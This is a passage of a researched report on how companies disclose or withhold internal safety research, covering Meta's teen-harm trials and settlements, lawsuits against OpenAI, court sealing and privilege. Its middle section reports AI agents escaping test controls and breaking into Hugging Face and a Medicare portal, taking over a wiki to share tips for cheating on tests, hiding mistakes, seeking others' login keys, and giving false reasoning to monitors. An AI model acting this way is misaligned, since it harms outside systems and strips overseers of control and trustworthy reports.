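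The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports damages of $6 million, of which Meta must pay $4.2 million. The jurors had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her depression and anxiety, not whether it was the only cause. The companies cited records of abuse at home and noted that her therapist had never listed social media as a factor. Both said they would appeal, and Meta maintained that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

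New Mexico's case then went to a second phase without a jury. On August 6, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the whole community, and ordered it to pay another $567 million. He also ordered changes for young users in the state, including a limit of 90 hours a month. Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) gives the combined total as $942 million. Meta said it would appeal the August ruling and that it had been open about how hard it is to find and remove harmful content.

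### The settlement with the states

The states' federal trial opened in Oakland on August 18. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presented the coalition's case to eight jurors, whose verdict would only have advised Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. The states and Meta settled on August 26, before Mark Zuckerberg had testified. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the judge approved the deal within hours. Meta denied the allegations throughout, and because of the settlement, neither the judge nor the jury decided whether the company had deceived the public about teenagers' mental health.

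Reports of the settlement give different totals and different numbers of states, mostly because they count different things:

- Hong (2026), in *Meta’s $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger*, describes up to $17.1 billion to settle a suit by 29 states. That is the number that sued together in 2023.
- Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) lists everyone who joined the $17.1 billion deal: 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. This is the group of 51 attorneys general that California's announcement mentions.
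- Texas made a separate agreement for over $1 billion, which brings the total to roughly $18 billion and 48 states. Only Florida and New Mexico stayed out of both deals.

Meta may also end up paying much less. News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026) reports that $12.1 billion over ten years is guaranteed, while another $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar safety features and making matching payments. These sums total $17.4 billion rather than $17.1 billion, perhaps because the conditional figure includes part of the Texas deal. Even if Meta paid the full $17.1 billion over ten years, each year's payment would average less than 1% of its 2025 revenue.

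The settlement requires Meta to limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default, block their access from midnight to 6 a.m. and hide the number of likes. It also bars Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features. An independent auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources" and may take concerns to the attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). This gives officials a new way to learn what the company is doing, but the terms California announced do not include a public archive like the one the tobacco settlements created, so parents and outside scientists will still depend on leaks, court exhibits and whatever the auditor or Meta chooses to publish.

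### The $25 billion judgment and the remaining cases

In October a different New Mexico judge, Francis Mathew, ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a case unrelated to teenagers' mental health. A jury had found Meta liable in September for misleading people about privacy and content moderation on Facebook, according to Boston 25 News. The case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data from roughly 87 million profiles. The cases are easy to confuse because the August settlement also released Meta from the other states' claims over Cambridge Analytica.

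The sum is so large because the jury counted some of the misleading statements once for every person in New Mexico, which produced more than 43 million violations. Meta argued that the state had not shown that anyone there saw the statements or was harmed by them, and that the company should pay at most $3.4 billion. Meta has said it will appeal.

Thousands of suits by families, school districts and local governments continue. In October Meta settled with two teenagers whose claims were about to go to trial in Los Angeles, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*. The trial was expected to go ahead against Snap alone, which gives the plaintiffs' lawyers less reason to show Meta's files to a jury.

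## What have AI developers disclosed late, or only after others did?

Most of Meta's research on teenagers came out through a leak or a lawsuit. AI developers have been slow to disclose a different kind of information, mostly reviews of incidents involving AI agents. An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, running programs and using websites. In several tests in 2026, agents got around the controls meant to contain them and reached other people's computers. The developer holds the test logs, so outsiders often depend on the developer to learn what happened.

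Three incidents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, are the best documented.

| | Hugging Face | German wiki | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Weekend of July 11 | May 24 to June 22 | June 19 |
| When OpenAI knew | July 20 | Not stated; someone on its network viewed the site on June 21 | By August 12 |
| When it told those affected or a government | About July 20 | It sent the European Union a report, on an undisclosed date | September 10 |
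| When the public learned | July 16 (the attack), July 21 (OpenAI's part) | September 4 | Late September |
| Who spoke first | Hugging Face | Outside researchers and Reuters | Australia's prime minister |

### Hugging Face

During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, but it didn't know whose they were. According to the timeline in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI didn't know either. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that had turned up in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realized that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement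 the next day.

OpenAI told Hugging Face ten days after the intrusion, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* correctly reports. For nearly all of that time, OpenAI had not worked out that its own models were responsible, which is a serious failure of monitoring but not withholding.

OpenAI's delay in disclosing the earlier warnings is harder to excuse. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the company admitted in its August 26 technical report that an internal team had seen models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. The public learned of these warnings three months after the first one, too late for Hugging Face to act on them.

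OpenAI did publish them itself, along with the embarrassing finding that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. It had promised the report in July, while other AI executives were demanding details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It also commissioned a 91-page analysis from two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, so their analysis can't confirm what the company knew in May and June.

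### The German wiki

The clearest case of a developer keeping quiet involves DseWiki, a nearly abandoned wiki for German programmers. OpenAI's agents had taken it over and used it to swap tips for cheating on their tests. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco, browsing as a person would, first appeared on June 21. The agents stopped editing the next day. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, came across the posts in late August and published their findings on September 4. On September 5, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

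OpenAI concedes that it did not disclose the episode, but there is a dispute over when it understood what had happened and why it said nothing. It was silent for almost eleven weeks if we count from the visit of June 21. However, the visit shows only that somebody looked, and OpenAI has not said when it learned of the activity. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), Reuters reported that company officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face.

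Four people also told Reuters that people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted attempts to widen the investigation (reported in Spanish in La Nación's *Agentes de IA de OpenAI secuestraron un sitio web alemán*). Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* quotes the company's reply: "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." Without internal documents, the claim of resistance remains an allegation.

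OpenAI explained that it had long treated misalignment, meaning a model's failure to follow what people intend, as a research question. It reported such behaviour in research publications and in system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a new model to describe its tests and risks. It saw the wiki as another example of behaviour it had already described there, whereas the Hugging Face attack was a security breach and went through the usual procedure for one. This is a believable explanation of why OpenAI did not treat the wiki as an emergency, but it does less to explain the company's dealings with Congress. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reports that Representative Pat Ryan and a colleague wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer.

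European officials may have known more. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe ones. Nolan found no US law that required OpenAI to disclose incidents like these.

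### The Medicare portal

On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching Australian medical spending got into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent reached non-public files, though neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that it saw patient records.

The dates come mostly from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in Australia's parliament on November 23, at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out:

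- By August 12, OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- On September 10, the company emailed an address where the agency that runs Medicare takes security tips from the public. The agency noticed the message a day and a half later.
- On September 15, the agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline.
- On September 19, the prime minister's office learned of the breach.

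For the first 54 days, up to August 12, OpenAI seems to have been another company that failed to notice a problem. The next 29 days are more troubling, because OpenAI knew of a weakness in a government server and the agency did not, so nobody could repair it. OpenAI may have spent some of that time checking the finding, and a review of that size must have produced many false leads, but it could have sent a short private warning before finishing its investigation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of his "extreme concern", particularly over how long the company took to notify authorities after discovering the problem, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. OpenAI responded that it became aware in August, and that its models "took actions we did not intend".

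The Australian government caused part of the delay in telling the public. Its staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and the agency's head of information security planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Albanese then disclosed the breach himself, in New York during the United Nations General Assembly. Keeping a security flaw confidential until it is fixed is normal practice, so this second delay is much easier to defend than the first.

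### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* mentions these break-ins alongside OpenAI's incidents. Meta also said after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, Google confirmed an incident from a test in May.

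These gaps of three or four months run from the test to the announcement, so they include any time before the developer noticed the problem and can't show withholding. OpenAI missed the Medicare breach for almost two months, and another developer could easily have missed something similar. The sequence does suggest that publicity mattered. OpenAI began its own wider review partly because of the Hugging Face attack, which may also have prompted other developers to search their logs or to announce what they had already found.

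### What developers published unasked

On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on its own initiative. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, searched for other people's login keys or uploaded files to public websites without asking. OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026).

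Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists the discovery dates OpenAI gave as May 25, July 9 and August 9, so the company had known of these incidents for 38 to 114 days when it disclosed them. The uploads took place in October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI noticed them in May and disclosed them in September, about eleven months after the first one.

Under OpenAI's new procedure, any employee can flag a case for review. The company promises to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. If managers decide against publishing, the employee can appeal to senior leadership. These deadlines are far shorter than the summer's delays, but OpenAI decides which cases qualify for them. Complex cases that involve third parties follow a slower process, and the Medicare breach would probably have been one of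 those. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has limits and that legislators should expand existing transparency laws.

Other voluntary disclosures covered things outsiders were unlikely to find. In August, Anthropic published a risk report describing "Model 2", an unreleased model that its staff used heavily, and said it had no plans to release it (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). In October it reported more incidents in which its models had exploited software flaws, submitted real online forms or evaded limits on their access. Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the impact was limited and no customer data was involved. The cigarette makers never published anything comparable about their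 own products. Still, a developer that chooses what to publish can also leave things out, and outsiders can't see what it omitted.

### Reported limits on what staff may publish

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former scientists, that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic faced a six-month wait. Some of the scientists said DeepMind was reluctant to release work that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

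In December, WIRED, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had become more hesitant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the company, had told colleagues that his team was under pressure to act as an advocate for OpenAI. The company replied that its economists did rigorous work and that it had widened their scope.

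The DeepMind account mostly describes ordinary trade secrecy, meant to protect ideas from competitors. A paper showing that Gemini performs badly would count as internal risk research only if the poor performance could hurt somebody. The OpenAI account fits the definition better, because lost jobs are a harm that the company's product may cause. If the account is accurate, what OpenAI did resembles partial publication. Neither report identified a suppressed study that was finished and showed a serious danger, so both remain allegations of a general reluctance to publish.

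### The Axios report of November 24

In November 2026 the news site Axios published broader claims from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, many employees doubted that the companies could safely release their newest models. Some thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

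The sources had two main worries. The first was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests. A more capable model also gets better at earning the reward by cheating, even if that means bypassing safety controls. The second was the written reasoning that models produce before they answer, which researchers read for signs of bad behaviour. The most advanced models reportedly reveal less of this reasoning, and sometimes write false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* quotes one researcher as saying that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

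An Anthropic spokesperson answered that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that Anthropic may slow down or hold models back even at a cost. The company had delayed the early training of one recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. In a post on November 18, six days before the Axios report, it had said it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour during training, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026).

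The worry is probably widespread, given the number of sources. But the sources are anonymous, and a worried employee's opinion is weaker evidence than a test result. Much of what they described was also public by then. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September, had found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning could reveal about misbehaviour. In one of the six incidents published that month, models left themselves instructions to hide mistakes from users. If the companies are withholding something here, it is probably the detailed results for unreleased models.

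AI developers acknowledge the general danger of their products, whereas cigarette makers denied it. In July, 1,386 employees of AI developers signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for regulating the pace of AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic's share prospectus also lists existential risks to humanity. But these general warnings can't replace data, because a reader can't tell from them which model did what, or how often.

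### Shorter delays, and models nobody outside can test

These cases came to light much faster than the older ones. About fifteen weeks passed between the first edit to the wiki and the first news story, while some of the cigarette makers' internal reports stayed hidden for decades. This comparison overstates the difference, because developers have been running agents like these for only a short time, and a case that takes ten years to expose could not have come out yet.

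A short delay in disclosure can also matter more for an AI model than for a cigarette, because AI developers replace their models within months, while tobacco smoke was as dangerous in the 1990s as it had been in the 1950s. OpenAI discovered on July 9 that models had been hiding mistakes during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. By the time it published this, it had been releasing the more capable GPT-6 Astra for about two weeks. The finding could still help researchers learn how such behaviour starts, but it came late for anyone deciding whether to rely on Sol.

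Companies can keep a product's risks secret more easily when they don't release it. In the 1950s, scientists could buy cigarettes and paint the tar on mice, even if manufacturers withheld what they knew. Nobody outside OpenAI can test a model that it doesn't release. An unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and The Next Web reports that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the attack.

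These incidents also gave few people an injury to sue over. Hugging Face had damage to repair, but the wiki was almost unused and the Medicare portal held statistics. So far, officials have made more of the requests for information, including California's attorney general, who has subpoenaed OpenAI.

The researchers found the wiki by a method not used in the older cases. Without a leaked document or a court order, they searched the internet for signs of stray agents and rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. This method works only when agents leave traces in public. OpenAI's agents also used one of the company's internal software repositories as a message board, and outsiders learned of that because OpenAI told them.

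## How does a lawsuit force research into the open, and where does it stop?

A lawsuit can force an AI developer to hand over test results and incident logs that it could otherwise keep private. But these records go to the opposing party, and most of them may never become public.

Court files used to be more open. In 1978 Ron Motley, a lawyer for workers with asbestos disease, found a list of evidence in a public court file in Newark, New Jersey. The list led him to the papers of Sumner Simpson, once the president of an asbestos company. Simpson had written in 1935 that "the less said about asbestos" the better. Motley shared the papers with other lawyers, a reporter and a member of Congress, and hearings followed within months.

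A lawyer would struggle to do this today, according to Claims Journal's *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019), part of a Reuters investigation. The federal rules of 1938 required the parties to file key discovery material in court, where anyone could read it. In 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court held that such material is not a public part of a trial, and since 2000 a federal rule has barred the parties from filing it until they use it in the case. Companies lobbied for the change, and court clerks, who had to store millions of pages, also wanted it.

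### Surviving a motion to dismiss

A suit begins with a complaint, and the defendant usually responds by asking the judge to dismiss it. The judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and decides whether they amount to a plausible legal claim. In a product case, the plaintiff must allege an injury, a believable link between it and the product, and a duty that the company broke.

Judges often postpone discovery until they decide the motion to dismiss, so plaintiffs may have to describe the company's wrongdoing before they can see its files. That is hardest when the claim depends on what the company knew. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that Elon Musk's AI company xAI lost because it could not plausibly allege, even on a second attempt, that OpenAI had knowingly obtained or used its secrets. When a case ends this way, the defendant's research stays inside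 the company.

### Document requests and depositions

If the case survives, the plaintiff requests categories of documents and questions witnesses under oath in depositions. The company's own lawyers search the files, object to requests they consider too broad and hold back what they say is privileged. Research can stay hidden at this stage because the plaintiff doesn't know to ask for it.

Claims Journal (2019), in another part of the Reuters series, describes how Paula Lawlor got around this problem. She was a researcher for lawyers suing General Motors (GM) over weak car roofs. Lawyers in other cases had sent her documents, so when she joined a new case in 2003 she knew which crash tests to request.

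Judges can also order a company to hand over far more than it wants to. News organisations and authors suing OpenAI over copyright asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations and accepted the company's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search these and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, reports that a judge ordered the company to produce all 20 million, because even conversations that didn't involve those works could bear on its fair use defence. A protective order still prevents the public from reading them.

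### Protective orders and seals

A protective order applies to documents that the parties exchange in private. The judge needs only "good cause" to issue one, and the two sides often draft it together. Stanford Law School's *The Litigation Transparency Project* reviewed 300 such orders and found that judges had approved more than three-quarters without substantial changes. A plaintiff's lawyer has a reason to agree, since the company usually won't release any documents until she does.

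Once a lawyer attaches a document to a motion, it becomes a court record, which the public has a right to see. To keep it secret, a party needs a sealing order, and most federal appeals courts require a compelling reason and specific findings from the judge. Two large studies suggest that judges rarely apply this standard properly. The first is a Reuters investigation, which *The Federal Judiciary in the 21st Century* (Levine and Girion, 2019) described to Congress. The second, *[Sealed Document]* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2026), is a broader study of civil cases.

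| | Levine and Girion | Engstrom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases searched by computer | 3.2 million federal civil suits, 2006–2016 | More than 2 million federal civil cases filed 2005–2011 |
| Cases with sealed material | At least 65% of product-liability cases | About 3% of all cases, and 10% of those that reached summary judgment (a request to decide the case without a trial) |
| What people then read | Court records of 115 of the largest groups of product cases | More than 600 sealing orders |
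| What they found | Sealed health or safety evidence in about half of the groups; no explanation from the judge in 85% of those | Half cited no legal standard; 3% made a specific finding of fact |

The 65% figure does not show how often courts hide a danger. Injury cases contain many medical records, which courts have good reason to seal, and this may explain part of the gap between 65% and 3%. The reporters' review of the 115 groups is better evidence. They used public passages and other filings to work out what the sealed material was about, and counted a group only if that material clearly concerned health or safety. Their count of 55 may therefore be too low, although the largest product cases are also the most likely to contain such evidence.

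Engstrom and colleagues also found that judges granted about 90% of requests to seal, and that about three-quarters of the requests went unopposed. The study acknowledges that the approval rate could be high because lawyers ask only when they have good grounds, but the thin reasoning in the orders makes that less likely.

Reuters found that plaintiffs' lawyers had filed the evidence under seal in nearly all of the 55 groups. The lawyers challenged the company's claims of confidentiality in 23, and judges nearly always sided with the company. A challenge is also expensive. In 2004, one of Lawlor's employers, Garo Mardirossian, won the right to share GM's crash tests with regulators after months of work that he valued at about $100,000. Lawlor took more than 1,000 pages to the federal car safety agency, which doubled its roof-strength standard in 2009. The agency was already considering a stronger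 standard, so her papers may not have changed the outcome. GM said that confidentiality rules had not been an obstacle to safer cars.

### Trial and settlement

Lawyers usually have to show their evidence in open court at trial, but they select a small part of what they received. Even that part doesn't always stay public. In another roof case, a judge ruled in 1993 that about ten GM exhibits would remain confidential even though lawyers had openly cited them in front of a jury.

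Most product cases settle before trial, and any sealed evidence then normally stays sealed. West Virginia's suit against Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, shows how long this can keep evidence from the public. The state sued in 2001 and received thousands of pages on how Purdue marketed the drug. In 2004 the judge ruled that the evidence could convince a jury that the company's sales pitch was dangerously false, but he sealed it at both sides' request. Purdue then settled for $10 million. Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) recounts that the public learned what was in the documents only in 2016, when the Los Angeles Times published a report based on leaked copies. The documents indicated that the drug often wore off before the promised 12 hours, which left patients in withdrawal or pain.

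Purdue called it misleading to suggest that it had used court secrecy to withhold safety information, and said it had always given the FDA what the agency required. Nobody can tell how many overdose deaths an earlier release would have prevented in those 12 years, but doctors prescribed the drug throughout that time without seeing the evidence.

### Why states are better placed to sue

Documents do not always become public when a government sues. When West Virginia sued Purdue, it accepted secrecy to get the documents without a long fight, according to the state's former chief deputy attorney general. Minnesota, by contrast, insisted on opening the cigarette makers' files as part of its settlement.

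States still have large advantages over an injured customer. Under many state consumer-protection laws, an attorney general can sue over misleading statements without proving that they injured any particular person. The state therefore doesn't have to prove that the product caused one individual's illness, the point on which many smokers lost. As Minnesota's case showed, a state can also afford a long lawsuit and hire outside law firms. PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues* notes that at least six states had used such firms to sue technology companies.

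A private plaintiff has a duty to herself and her family, and often needs money quickly. If the company offers a good settlement on condition that the documents stay secret, her lawyer must put her interests ahead of the public's. An attorney general represents the public and can more easily refuse such an offer.

### Families against OpenAI

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that plaintiffs filed seven more suits in California in early November over suicides and delusions. Those plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI had released its GPT-4o model without adequate safety measures.

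Unlike smokers, these plaintiffs often have a written record of the chatbot's replies to the user. This record helps them plead a plausible link between the chatbot and a death, but it can't show what OpenAI's own tests had found about that danger or whether anyone at the company had proposed a fix. In these cases, the public has mostly seen users' conversations and the families' accusations, not internal safety research.

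The cases are moving slowly through the courts. One concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. Adams's estate sued OpenAI in state court, where a judge combined its case with a dozen others. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a judge let the federal suit continue in April 2026. He found the two suits different enough to proceed side by side, but did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

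OpenAI also wants a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The accused gunman had allegedly consulted ChatGPT about weapons and crowded places. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that would have prevented the attack. OpenAI has said elsewhere that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources. If the judge agrees that the company had no such duty, the plaintiff may never get to ask what it knew about users who plan violence.

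### Florida and the eight states

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on June 1, 2026, and also named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings". This is a direct allegation of withholding, but the warnings themselves would still have to come out in discovery or at trial. OpenAI responded that it had introduced parental controls and age-detection tools, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI, claiming it’s downplaying safety issues*.

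On September 28 Florida asked the court for a temporary order against OpenAI (Perry (2026), in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). The order would stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails from a third party. Florida may be a good place to get company research made public, because it is one of a few states that limit the sealing of health and safety records.

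In October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse the company of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and each filed in its own state courts, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Separate suits give the states several chances to obtain documents, and any made public in one case can help lawyers in the others. OpenAI may try to move the cases to federal court. A dispute over such a move delayed Boulder's suit against the oil companies for five years.

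Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that Iowa and Nebraska also cite incidents involving OpenAI's runaway agents, including the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had already published much of this material. The suits were only weeks old while these incidents were still in the news, so the complaints mainly show what the states could learn without discovery.

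### Musk v. OpenAI

The largest release of OpenAI's internal papers came from a lawsuit that wasn't about withheld research. Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had abandoned its non-profit mission. Before the trial in spring 2026, the court unsealed thousands of pages, including parts of depositions of Altman and the company's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, according to the technology newsletter Sources.

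Most of the prominent material concerned who controlled the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that lawyers at the trial showed emails, diary entries and text messages, and that two former board members described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. A collection of the exhibits hosted on Hugging Face includes messages from the days in November 2023 when the board dismissed Altman.

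Some testimony did concern safety. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she added that this model was not a huge risk but the company needed to set strong precedents for later ones. She also conceded that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. She described a lapse in procedure and did not reveal any hidden finding that a model was dangerous.

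Musk's suit suggests that a rich opponent can get extensive access to a developer's files. But his lawyers looked for evidence of a broken promise, and a safety researcher would have asked for other material. Other plaintiffs can reuse what he obtained. In May 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to give three executives' depositions from his case to plaintiffs suing it over copyright (Weld (2026), in *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL*).

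### A catastrophe without a plaintiff

Suppose a developer's tests show that an unreleased model could help someone make a dangerous virus. Nobody has fallen ill yet, and federal courts generally hear only plaintiffs whose injury has happened or is imminent. A person who sued out of fear of a future pandemic would probably lose on a motion to dismiss, so the developer would never have to search its files. After a pandemic, there would be many plaintiffs, but the research would come out too late to prevent it.

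The state suits test this limit. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes one of the eight complaints as saying the public already faces "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that these models are aligned with human values. Under many consumer-protection laws, an attorney general can make such a claim without an injured customer, but usually needs a misleading statement or an unfair practice in selling something. Public claims that ChatGPT is safe may be enough for a case about ChatGPT, but they are a weaker basis for demanding tests of a model that isn't for sale, especially since OpenAI has warned the public about catastrophic risks.

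How much the states can request will depend on which claims survive. If judges narrow the cases to chatbots and children, OpenAI can object that tests for biological weapons are irrelevant. If the wider claims survive, or if OpenAI defends itself by saying it tests its models carefully, the states will have a better argument for seeing those tests. In the copyright case, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang used similar reasoning when she ordered OpenAI to produce conversations relevant to its defence.

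Even then, the public might see little. Courts accept national security and trade secrets as reasons to seal a record, and detailed instructions for a weapon would be a much stronger reason than GM had for hiding crash tests. A protective order may also leave a lawyer who finds a serious danger in a developer's files with no legal way to warn anybody, unless it includes an exception for showing dangerous findings to a regulator. Lawyers could ask for that exception, and the federal car safety agency has recommended such exceptions to judges since 2016.

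## Can a firm's lawyers keep research secret?

A protective order limits who may read a document after a company hands it over. Privilege is stronger because it lets the company withhold the document. The company lists each withheld document in a privilege log with a short description, and the other side has to decide from those descriptions which privilege claims to challenge.

### Advice, a study, and a study for a lawyer

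Attorney-client privilege exists so that clients will be frank with their lawyers. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, a 2025 ruling against Meta, lists eight elements of the privilege. Together, they cover a message that a client sends in confidence and that relates to legal advice he is seeking from a lawyer acting as a lawyer. The client can permanently protect such a message from disclosure by either of them, unless he waives the protection. Whoever claims the privilege has to prove that it applies.

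Work-product protection covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare in anticipation of a lawsuit. It is weaker than attorney-client privilege in that an opponent can get the material by showing a substantial need for it, except for a lawyer's own opinions, which most US jurisdictions fully protect (McDermott 2002, *The Assault on the Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Doctrine*). McDermott represented the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds and wrote as a critic of how courts had treated the industry.

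Suppose a company studies whether its product harms children. Three documents might follow.

- A lawyer writes a memo on the legal risk that the study creates. This is privileged.
- The researchers write up the study. If the company wanted it for ordinary business reasons, it is not privileged, and sending a copy to the lawyer doesn't change that.
- A lawyer commissions a second study. If she needs it to prepare for a lawsuit, work-product protection probably covers it. If the company would have needed the same study anyway to design or sell the product, the claim is much weaker.

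In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished communications with a lawyer from the facts communicated. Upjohn, a drug maker, suspected that a subsidiary had made improper payments to foreign officials, and its lawyers sent managers a questionnaire. The Court held that the answers were privileged, so tax investigators couldn't obtain them. But the investigators could ask the same managers what had happened, because telling a lawyer about a fact doesn't make the fact secret.

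Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers applied this distinction to research in August 2026, during the states' trial against Meta. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports her example: a lawyer tells a researcher to change report A, and the company then publishes a revised version, A1. The lawyer's message may stay privileged, but the researcher can still testify about what was in report A.

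So privilege alone should not hide a finding, but it can hide who wanted the finding changed and why. Plaintiffs often need that information to prove that a company acted deliberately. The rule also helps only plaintiffs who know that A existed.

### The cigarette makers' special projects

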